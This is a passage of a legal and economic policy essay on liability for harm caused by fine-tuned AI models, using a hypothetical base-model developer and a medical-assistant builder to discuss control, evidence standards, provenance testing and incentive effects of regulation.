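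When Aster hosts the assistant, it carries out the fine-tuning and can update or withdraw the model at any time, so the modification is within its control under the directive. Hosting alone does not give it effective control of Brook's decisions, however. Aster's best defence is that Brook's training file amounted to instructions from the maker of the finished product. A court might accept this defence for a hidden error in the file, but Aster would have to prove it. In Florida, a standard service open to any customer would be weaker evidence of participation than the tailored services described in Garcia.

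In the advertising variant, the web page does not add to Aster's liability if it only praises Brook's product. Branding could, because the directive treats a company as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the product or letting someone else do so. Calling the product "Aster Dose, by Aster and Brook" would probably be enough. A developer that requires derivatives to carry its brand, as Meta does in its Llama 3.1 licence, takes some risk of being treated as the manufacturer, though it could argue that the name only identifies a component.

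Component liability can also fail to cover a developer that should pay. Suppose Aster's base model is sound, but Aster's managers run Brook's project and order the launch without the kidney tests. The defect then comes from decisions about the assistant, not from the component Aster supplied. Unless a court also treats Aster as a maker of the assistant, the patient would need to show that Aster directed the work, and a control test would suit that claim better.

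## What counts as evidence of control

A patient who says that Aster ran Brook's project has to prove it, but most of the evidence is in the two companies' messages, staff records and server logs. Courts have faced the same difficulty in cases against governments, which also keep their own records and seldom volunteer damaging ones. Courts have let claimants rely on circumstantial evidence, but this has worked better for proving what a government knew than what it ordered.

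### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in a channel in Albanian waters. The Royal Navy had checked the channel in early 1945 and found it clear. It swept the channel again three weeks after the explosions and cut loose 22 newly laid mines. Nobody could prove who had laid them, so the International Court of Justice (1949) had to infer Albania's role from indirect evidence.

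Britain's main argument was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. A naval officer named Kovacic testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days earlier, but the Court held that this did not prove what the ships did after they left port. Britain also pointed to a treaty of friendship between Yugoslavia and Albania. The Court replied that even a close alliance did not show that the allies had committed a crime together, and it required more certainty for so grave an accusation.

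Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must at least have known. The Court said that Albania's control of its waters neither proved knowledge nor shifted the burden of proof to Albania. But because a state's exclusive control of its territory often keeps a foreign victim from getting direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", as long as the inferences left no reasonable doubt.

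Some of the inferences came from Albania's behaviour. It had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. It protested to the United Nations about Britain's sweeping of the mines but not about the minefield, although mines laid without its consent would have been a serious violation of its sovereignty. It also opened no investigation.

The Court drew other inferences from an experiment. It sent experts to the coast, where they watched a blacked-out boat from a look-out post on a moonless night. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at up to about 1,900 metres. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore, and the experts had estimated that the work kept them in the area for at least two hours. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

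A host like Aster is in a similar position to Albania. Its control of the servers is a good reason to let the patient rely on inference, though it does not prove that Aster knew what was wrong with Brook's assistant. A court could copy the night test by giving experts Brook's training file, having them follow Aster's normal review procedure, and seeing whether they notice that the answers never mention a pharmacist. In the download variant there is less reason to relax the rules, because Aster controls nothing that would keep the patient from learning what Brook did.

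### How certain must a court be?

In the 2007 genocide case, Bosnia asked the ICJ to decide on the balance of probabilities, while Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges came closer to Serbia's position. They required "fully conclusive" evidence both that the crimes had happened and that they were attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. This second standard sounds slightly less strict, but the judges did not explain the difference.

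Bosnia also argued that Serbia should have to disprove attribution, because Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records. The judges refused to shift the burden or order Serbia to produce the full text, noting that Bosnia already had a great many documents from the Yugoslavia tribunal. Their refusal is hard to reconcile with the Corfu Channel case, since only Serbia could supply the missing passages.

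A claim against Aster should not need such strong proof. The judges wanted near certainty because the charge was genocide, whereas civil courts in England and the United States normally ask only whether a fact is more likely than not. Evidence that made it 70 per cent likely that Aster's managers ordered the launch would be enough in an ordinary civil court, though not in The Hague.

The ICJ's way of weighing evidence transfers better. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, pays particular attention to admissions against a party's own interest, and is cautious about material prepared for the case. It gave no weight to the inclusion of charges in the tribunal's indictments, because an indictment contains only one side's allegations, but it treated findings after a full trial as highly persuasive. On this approach, Garcia's complaint would prove nothing about Google's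 role in Character.AI. A worried chat message from an Aster engineer the day before the launch would count for more than the same engineer's polished statement two years later.

### Europe's answer to hidden evidence

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains. To help with technical material that only the manufacturer has, the directive lets an injured person ask a court for access to relevant evidence the manufacturer holds, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The claim only has to be "plausible" at that stage (Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe’s Product Liability Rules Adopted*).

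If the manufacturer does not hand over the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. A rule like this would have given Serbia a strong reason to produce the blacked-out passages. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Because the claimant still has to show this likelihood and the manufacturer may rebut the presumption, Hacker and Holweg slightly overstate the change when they call it a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof for machine learning.

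None of these presumptions covers control. They could help the patient show that Aster's model was defective, but not that Aster's managers ordered the launch. If the patient sues for carelessness, national law usually requires the patient to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg think proving fault will sometimes be impossible when several companies have worked on a model. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased this problem, but withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing back AI liability rules in October 2026.

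### What each kind of record proves

The table ranks the evidence a claimant might find by how closely it usually relates to the conduct that hurt the patient. That conduct was Brook's decision to launch the assistant without testing it on kidney patients.

| Evidence, from closest to most remote | What it can prove about Aster |
|---|---|
| Messages and support tickets | Who made the decision, and who knew about it at the time |
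| Shared staff | Who did the work, and whose orders they followed |
| Enforcement actually carried out | That Aster used its power, and that Brook gave way |
| Access to training data | What Aster could have learned before the launch |
| Server logs | What the assistant told the clinic, and what Aster's staff looked at |
| Power to suspend | What Aster could have prevented |
| Contracts and licence terms | What Aster was entitled to do |
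| Money received | That Aster gained from the assistant |

The order can change with the content. Someone who writes "Looks good" in a support ticket about a crashed training run is approving the repair, not the launch. The ticket is better evidence of what Aster had been told by that date, which can matter a great deal because some duties begin with notice. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it became aware of harmful autocomplete suggestions in its search engine.

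What a message leaves out can also be evidence. Suppose a clinic tells Aster about the wrong doses, and Aster then writes to Brook but complains only that Brook used the wrong version of its logo. A court could draw much the same conclusion as the judges did from Albania's protest about the minesweeping.

When two companies share staff, what each person did matters more than their job title. The edit history of the training file might show whether an Aster engineer or a Brook employee deleted the examples that mention a pharmacist. If the engineer deleted them on orders from Brook's managers, that is evidence that Aster helped Brook, but if an Aster manager gave the order, it is evidence that Aster directed the work.

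Past enforcement is stronger evidence of control than a right Aster has never used. If Aster once made Brook postpone a launch over the wording of an advertisement, Aster could hardly argue later that Brook would have ignored a warning about patients. But making Brook postpone the launch would not show that Aster decided which tests to run.

Logs may contain the recommendation that the clinic followed and a record of whether anyone at Aster opened Brook's file. But a host that stores answers for only 30 days could delete that recommendation before the patient finds out which company ran the model. A lawyer should therefore ask every likely company to preserve its records before working out which of them to sue.

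A contract is stronger evidence of control over the harmful release if it gives Aster the right to approve each release, although the patient would still have to show that Aster used that right. A general usage policy is much weaker evidence, because someone who downloads a model may never have agreed to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to without giving people proper notice.

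Money is usually evidence only that Aster had an interest in Brook's success. It would be stronger evidence of control if Aster had promised Brook a bonus for launching by 1 March, with or without the tests.

Several weak pieces of evidence can be convincing together. The judges in the Corfu Channel case gave special weight to linked facts that lead to a single conclusion. Suppose Aster's rules require a specialist to read every medical training file, a log shows that the specialist opened Brook's file, and the next morning the specialist asked a colleague how doses differ for kidney patients. Few judges would believe that Aster had missed the issue, but they would still have no evidence that Aster ordered the launch.

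### Which base model did it come from?

A claimant first has to know which developer's model the product is built on, and whoever modified the model may not want to say. Provenance testing is meant to determine this from the models themselves.

The task is easiest if investigators have the weights of both models. If Brook used LoRA, they can subtract Aster's matrix W from the corresponding matrix in Brook's assistant. If Aster's model is the parent, the remainder is Brook's small correction BA, apart from rounding errors. If that correction has rank 8, every row of the remainder is a mixture of the same eight rows. Subtracting an unrelated model's weights leaves no such pattern. The changes from ordinary fine-tuning are less regular, but the weights usually stay much closer to the parent's than to any unrelated model's.

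If Brook offers the assistant only over the internet, investigators have to compare answers instead. They can ask the assistant, Aster's model and a group of unrelated models the same questions. If the assistant's answers match those of Aster's model far more often than the unrelated models' answers match one another, the assistant was probably built from Aster's model.

A match is weaker evidence when investigators compare many models. Suppose a test finds the true parent 90 per cent of the time and wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated models. If investigators try it on 200 base models, one of which is the parent, they can expect about two false matches, and they will miss the parent one time in ten. A match is much stronger evidence if an invoice already suggests that the parent is Aster's model and investigators test only that one.

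A model trained to imitate Aster's will also give similar answers, even though it contains none of Aster's weights, and two versions from the same developer may be hard to tell apart. A match also doesn't show how many people changed the model. Brook might have started from a hobbyist's derivative, and the hobbyist, not Brook, might have trained away the referral to a pharmacist.

Even a conclusive match is not evidence of control. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain tried to link the mines to Yugoslavia by claiming that no other neighbouring state had that type. The judges were not satisfied that Yugoslavia had any, and thought that such facts would not support a firm conclusion even if proved.

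### Did the base model already have the fault?

Once investigators know the base model, they can compare it with the derivative. Hacker and Holweg recommend this comparison. They would generally hold the original developer liable only if its model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, and would hold both the developer and the modifier liable if the modification made the problem worse. In their example, a chatbot that decides who can get car insurance discriminates against some customers. If the unmodified model does the same, a modifier that has compensated those customers could reclaim the money from the original developer.

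Investigators can easily miss a rare fault if they ask too few questions. Suppose Aster's model wrongly recommends a normal dose for a kidney patient once in 200 answers, and Brook's assistant does so once in 20. If investigators question Aster's model 100 times, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) that they see no wrong answers. They would then probably blame Brook alone. With 1,000 questions, the chance of missing the fault falls below 1 per cent.

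The larger test would not show whether Brook's training caused this patient's wrong answer. The original model already made the error, and the training made it ten times as common. If the training added errors without preventing any, about nine in ten of the wrong answers would be due to Brook. Investigators could get a better estimate for this case by repeating the clinic's exact question many times on both models, but it would still be only a probability.

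The comparison also has to use the right version of the base model, with the same settings and instructions as the clinic's system. If a host has retired the base model and kept no copy, nobody can run the comparison. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a repository where developers could voluntarily deposit the original versions of their models. The files would range from gigabytes to terabytes, which they consider manageable, but the training data would be too large and sensitive to include.

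Under their proposal, the law could presume that a model was defective and its developer at fault if the developer had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut this with documents, or by letting a neutral third party examine the evidence in confidence. Hacker and Holweg accept that this would need new legislation. The presumption would mainly affect companies that keep their models on their own servers, because a developer that publishes its weights has already made a copy available for anyone to test. That seems fair, since nobody else can preserve a hosted model. But depositing a copy would not be very voluntary if developers that declined started every lawsuit at a disadvantage.

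### Missing notices and incomplete model cards

Good documentation would make much of this investigation unnecessary. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They looked at licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let people reuse a model freely if they keep its licence text and copyright notice.

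They found 2,104 links in which an application used a model that came with both documents. The application had kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them, or 5.75 per cent. Of 4,077 models with a permissive licence label, only 132 included both the licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

Applications outside the 5.75 per cent may still be traceable. Jewitt and colleagues found the links by searching the applications' code for the models' names, so every application in the sample identified its model somewhere. The sample left out projects that no user had liked or starred, and models with no listed training data, and the researchers warn against applying the rate beyond the sample. The rate is good evidence that people ignore the paperwork even when it is easy to copy.

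They also found that developers had named a base model for 29.6 per cent of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and had no base model to name, so the share of derivatives with an undisclosed origin is unknown. Developers had named the training data for only 7.1 per cent of the models, and a claimant might need that information to show what a modifier had changed.

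Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, a page describing the model and its limits. About three quarters of the cards mentioned safety, but only 106 models (21.2 per cent) had an acceptable use policy. They measured safety coverage largely by searching for keywords, so a vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" could count.

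The cards also rarely disclosed, in any standard way, whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem, because people who build on the model cannot tell where its refusal behavior came from. They propose a standard safety card that would include this information. This card would help an honest firm such as Brook choose a model and defend itself later. It would be less useful against a modifier with something to hide, because modifiers write their own cards.

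### Should each company have to prove its share?

When the records are this poor, whoever has the burden of proof will often lose. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests moving that burden from the victim to the companies behind an AI product, which may include a data supplier, a base model developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer. Hilbert bases this on the American Superfund law of 1980, which covers the cleanup of polluted land. As Hilbert describes it, the law makes each contributor liable for its share unless that contributor shows otherwise.

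The actual law is harsher, because a company responsible for part of the pollution may have to pay for the whole clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Two railway companies did so in the 2009 *Burlington Northern* case, which Hilbert cites. The Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's estimate that they owed 9 per cent of the cost, based on the area of their land, the length of the polluter's lease and the chemicals that had leaked there.

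If Brook were bankrupt and each company owed only its own share, Brook's patient would lose whatever Brook owed. Under the harsher rule, Aster would have to pay for all of the harm unless it could show which part it was not responsible for, much as the United States had to in the *Zafiro* claim.

Responsibility for a model is also harder to divide than responsibility for a plot of land. The judge in *Burlington Northern* could multiply area by time. Hilbert would divide liability by how specifically each company's intentions shaped the harmful output, and by what it knew or should have known. These are reasonable ways to describe blame, but a court can't measure either of them.

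The clean-up law also requires a decision about who is responsible before anyone has to prove their share. A company must first fall into one of the law's categories, such as owning the polluted site. An AI version of the law that covered everyone who contributed would include the volunteers who compiled a dataset and the firm that rented out the computers. Most of them could not prove their share, because they never saw what happened next.

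Hilbert also mentions the American fund for people injured by vaccines, which is paid for by a tax on each dose. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay Brook's patient without anyone having to decide who controlled whom, but on its own it would give neither company much reason to be more careful.

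The clean-up rule would work better if it were narrower. The patient would first have to show that a company had supplied a defective model or broken a duty of its own. After that, each company would have to prove the facts it was best placed to record. Aster would have to show how its base model behaved before Brook changed it, and Brook would have to show what its training added and which tests it ran. In the hosting variant, Aster would also have to account for the training file and the logs, because it holds both. In the download variant, Aster would not have to explain anything Brook did after taking a copy of the model.

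## Whether a control test rewards giving up control

A developer that publishes its weights and never asks what people do with them has no power over modifiers, receives few warnings and has few records for a court to examine. One that hosts derivatives and screens them can stop a dangerous product, but it also gives claimants more evidence. If responsibility depends on control after release, Aster could lower its legal risk by choosing the first approach, which protects patients less. Critics of the effective control test made a similar complaint about governments that limit their involvement with militias.

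### Not looking and letting go

A hypothetical example separates two temptations. Suppose medical products running on Aster's servers injure 100 patients a year, and each injury costs $1 million. Monitoring would cost Aster $5 million and prevent 80 of the injuries, so patients and Aster together would be $75 million better off.

If the law makes Aster pay compensation only when it knew of the danger, Aster pays nothing if it doesn't monitor. If it does monitor, it might see warning signs in 10 of the remaining 20 cases but act too late. It would then owe $10 million in compensation on top of the $5 million for monitoring, which is $15 million more than if it had not monitored.

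A court can remove this temptation by asking what Aster should have known, as the ICJ did with Serbia. If Aster should have noticed the 80 preventable injuries, it would owe $80 million for ignoring them, much more than monitoring would cost. But this also gives Aster more reason to give up hosting and publish its weights. If a developer that publishes its weights owes nothing for what modifiers do, the switch would now save Aster at least $15 million.

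A developer that stops hosting fine-tuned models to give up control loses the hosting revenue, though, and many companies would rather pay some compensation than lose a profitable service. Not checking what those models do costs a host nothing, so it is probably the stronger temptation.

Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned about a narrower version of the problem. If the law penalised developers for letting thieves steal their weights but not for publishing them openly, a developer could avoid liability by publishing the weights, since "what has been published openly can't be stolen".

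Liability can also push developers to keep their models closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that uncertain liability rules favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they keep custody of their models. A test of control after release favours publishing the weights, whereas a vague duty of care favours keeping them, because a developer that hosts its own model can still correct its mistakes.

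Developers also have a reason not to look for risks before release. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to find those risks. A developer that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan therefore wants rules that apply before anyone is hurt, as well as liability afterwards.

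### Who controlled the choice that mattered?

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues that people should answer for the choices they controlled. The developer controls how it trains, tests and releases a model, the product builder controls what the finished system may do, and the user controls deliberate misuse. On this view, Aster can't avoid responsibility by publishing its model, because publishing was its own choice. Buytaert compares this division of responsibility with American rules on drunk driving, which apply to drivers and, in many states, to bars that serve someone who is visibly drunk.

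The principle works less well after release. Drupal has a security team that receives private reports of flaws, prepares fixes and decides when to announce them. Buytaert would hold the project responsible for decisions like these, but not for a fraudster's website that runs on its code. A project that never set up such a team would be responsible for fewer decisions, unless the law required one.

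Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects to treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, because it changes what the model can do and how risky it is. Zhang would hold responsible whoever can control those changes. This fits Brook, whose training removed the referral to a pharmacist. Zhang would also require companies to disclose risks and keep records, and would judge by an objective standard whether they should have foreseen a new capability. These requirements would make ignorance less useful to companies. But if a developer could give up its ability to control changes by publishing the weights, the test would again reward giving up control.

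David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, would not blame developers for criminal uses of their models. In an interview for POLITICO's *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026), Sacks said that a developer is in no position to know exactly how people use its product. Microsoft, Sacks added, is not liable when a money launderer uses an Excel spreadsheet, as De Vynck reported in *Who takes responsibility for AI?*

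The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, gives a better reason for the same position. If the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. Howard would regulate high-risk uses instead, such as those in healthcare.

The spreadsheet comparison is fair when a criminal misuses a carefully tested model, but weaker when ordinary fine-tuning removes a safeguard, because the developer could have tested for that. Sacks's point about knowledge also depends partly on what the developer chooses to find out, since a developer that hosts the fine-tuned versions can inspect them.

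Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would put much more responsibility on developers. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior thinks the companies that train the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, possibly shared with hosts and deployers whose choices contribute to the harm. One reason, Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law & AI says in De Vynck's article, is that the people who best understand the risks work inside these companies, so making the companies pay would give them every incentive to reduce the danger.

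Lior's approach would make publishing a model's weights less useful as a way to escape liability, provided that the developer kept primary responsibility after releasing them. But Aster might then have to pay because Brook skipped the kidney tests, which Aster had no reason to run. American courts may not go that far without new legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers liable without proof of carelessness.

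### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Economic theory suggests that Howard's proposal to regulate uses instead of models could make products less safe, even though it would require the firm closest to patients to meet a standard.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a general developer and a specialist that adapts its model. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how far to raise the technology's performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it. In one illustration, the developer gets 80 per cent of the revenue and raises performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25, the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own costs. Depending on costs and revenue, a specialist may improve the technology, sell it without improving it, or stay out of the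 market.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add a regulator that announces minimum safety levels before the firms negotiate. In the simplest version, only safety matters. The developer raises it from zero to b₀, and the specialist raises it further to b₁. Revenue is r × b₁, and the developer's share of it is δ. The profits are:

Developer: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

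Specialist: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Either firm can refuse to take part, and then both earn nothing. The arithmetic is easiest if r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally.

The specialist moves last. It earns half a unit for each unit of safety it adds, so it adds safety until the next small improvement would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.25. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 after costs.

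Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the firms achieved on their own. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must do all the work or leave. The work costs the specialist 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it makes a small profit and stays. The developer can predict this. It earns 0.245 if it adds nothing, compared with 0.1875 before, so it adds nothing and final safety falls to 0.49.

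An even weaker rule can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the developer prefers to do nothing whenever half the required level is more than 0.1875, that is, when the requirement is above 0.375. A requirement of 0.38 therefore cuts final safety by 24 per cent, while one below 0.375 has no effect.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Profits (developer, specialist) |
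|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19, 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25, 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30, 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13, 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.25 |

A stricter rule on the specialist raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to stop the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit. When both firms must meet a suitable minimum, safety doubles and both earn more than without a rule.

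The two firms could not have achieved this with a promise. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.31 by adding only 0.25. The developer would expect the specialist to break its promise, so it would add less too. The rule lets each firm rely on the other.

Laufer and colleagues prove that with these cost functions some weak rule on the specialist alone lowers safety under any revenue split that gives both firms a share. Renegotiating the split does not prevent this. In their worked example, the firms learn of the 0.49 rule and then choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer's share rises to about 88 per cent and the specialist's profit falls to zero, but final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also found that rules can backfire in simulations where the firms invest in performance as well as safety.

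### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the firms share revenue that rises with safety. In the download variant Aster receives nothing from Brook's sales, so in this model it would add no safety with or without a rule, and would have none to withdraw. Real developers that publish weights have other reasons to make them safe, such as their reputation, but the model leaves these out. The result is therefore a better warning about hosting and paid partnerships than about free downloads.

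The model also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, but Brook's training removed a safe answer, and other modifiers remove refusals on purpose. A rule on specialists may be worth having for those cases even if it makes some developers less careful.

Safety is a single number in this version, so the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer admits that a medical software firm cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited from the base model. If Brook could not meet the standard without Aster's help, Aster would lose its share of the revenue by doing nothing, which would weaken the backfiring effect. But if the regulator could not detect the weaknesses either, Brook might sell a product that only appeared to meet the standard.

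Finally, the analysis assumes that the specialist always obeys the rule or leaves the market, and that nobody can sue the developer. Doing nothing would be less profitable for Aster if injured patients could sue it over a defective AI model. Laufer says that the analysis does not measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

A control test that left Brook solely responsible whenever Aster stayed uninvolved would be much like a rule that applied only to the specialist. The harm from such a test would depend on whether Aster also had its own duties.

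### Rules for modifiers, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with the risks of modified models. One is to regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against the firm that made a dangerous change, and well-meaning firms would know what the law required. The main drawback is that there are many firms to regulate. The number of organisations on Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. A modifier that works through someone else's servers may also lack the access it needs to find or fix a risk.

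Governments could instead require original developers to check who their customers are, restrict some changes and monitor use. Regulators would then have far fewer companies to supervise, and several large developers already claim to do some of this. But the regulator might have no power over a modifier that did something dangerous. A developer could also create a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid the developer to do. Or it could protect itself by banning modification and storing customers' conversations for long periods.

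The remaining option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies. This is quicker and cheaper, and liability applies only to harms that have happened. But many modifiers would ignore the guidance, and victims would struggle to prove carelessness without inside information.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance as a minimum. They would also have any new rules for original developers cover modifications that others are likely to make. They say governments should then watch for harm before regulating modifiers. Any such regulation should apply to modifiers who knowingly and significantly weaken a regulated model's safeguards, or who have other reasons to think their change creates an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable.

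This order avoids putting a weak rule on specialists alone, because developers get duties first. But it still leaves some reward for publishing. Williams and colleagues accept that many of the possible developer duties are impractical for open models. If the law required only monitoring and customer checks, Aster could still escape those duties by giving up its servers.

### Counting control at the moment of release

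A court or regulator could judge Aster on its decision to release the weights, which it made while it still had full control of them. If Aster had to test how easily other people could make the model dangerous, it would gain much less by releasing the weights and ignoring what others did with them.

The tests would have to include hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. The UK AI Security Institute suggests giving auditors full access to the model so that they can do this too. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit focused on the dangers of powerful technology, has drafted a template bill for American states that would assess a model's capabilities "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to plan for later modifications.

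A release-time duty needs a small addition, or Aster would have no legal reason to care about what happened after release. Aster can't switch off Brook's copy, but the law could require it to keep an address for reports, correct the version on its own download page and publish warnings, none of which requires control over modifiers.

The burden on open research could be heavy. A university group would need computing power and specialists to attack its own model before publishing it, and a worrying result might stop the release. Arnold suggests two limits for a stricter proposal, under which developers would pay for malicious uses of published weights even if they had been careful. Congress could restrict it to the largest developers, or let others apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions. Similar limits would help here, but drafters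 would have to define them carefully. For example, one condition in the Future of Life Institute's bill is that a model could cause death or serious injury if it ran without meaningful human control. A modest general-purpose model might meet that condition if someone used it to control a drug pump.

Small firms such as Brook would get better-tested models and clearer warnings, but they might have fewer models to choose from. Buytaert worries that rules only the largest companies can satisfy would protect those companies from competition. To keep bans on release rare, Buytaert would require clear evidence that a release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

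### Protecting a developer that looks

Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 an American court held that CompuServe, which did not review what others published on its service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it knew nothing about. In 1995 another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it screened users' posts. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which allowed services to moderate posts without becoming liable for them. But courts read the law so broadly that it also protected services that moderated very little.

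A law for AI hosts could avoid that result by making the protection conditional. Aster's screening would not count as control over Brook, and a single ambiguous warning would not prove that Aster knew about a danger if Aster followed it up promptly. If Aster ignored the warning, it would lose the protection. A host that did no monitoring would get no protection, and a court would ask what reasonable monitoring would have shown.

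The law can also require companies to ask questions. Williams and colleagues point to EU rules on chemicals that people can use to make bombs. Suppliers must report suspicious transactions and check that buyers have a legitimate purpose, so a seller that never asked can't use ignorance as a defence. The law could similarly require a host to ask what a medical product is for and how the customer has tested it.

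This repair would do little harm to open research, since nobody can monitor most downloaded copies. Researchers who use hosted models to study dangerous subjects might be refused and reported more often. Brook would have to reveal more about its product, and clinics would lose some privacy. A small host could struggle to pay for monitoring that Aster could easily afford, so the law should require less of it when its products are unlikely to hurt anyone. Patients would also lose some claims in which an early warning looks obvious only in hindsight.

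### Sharing the bill

Arnold proposes joint and several liability, which would let an injured person claim the full amount from any responsible company, as the EU's product liability directive does. Arnold would also limit contracts that make smaller firms cover a developer's liability, because a few powerful developers could otherwise demand such terms from everyone who needs their models.

By itself, this would not solve the incentive problem. It only divides the cost among companies that are already responsible, so Aster could still avoid paying by publishing its weights and staying out of what others do with them. Lawmakers could prevent this by making every original developer liable for harm done by derivatives, whether or not it was careless, so that Aster could not escape liability by publishing.

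That would be very hard on open research. A host can add the expected cost of claims to its prices, but a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. A university might owe compensation because a firm it had never heard of skipped a test. Hosted customers could suffer too, because Aster might refuse to serve small firms or require them to buy expensive insurance. Brook might also test less if it expected Aster to pay.

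Sharing liability only among companies that supplied a defective model or broke their own duty would avoid most of these problems. But if Brook alone was at fault and went bankrupt, the injured patient might recover nothing.
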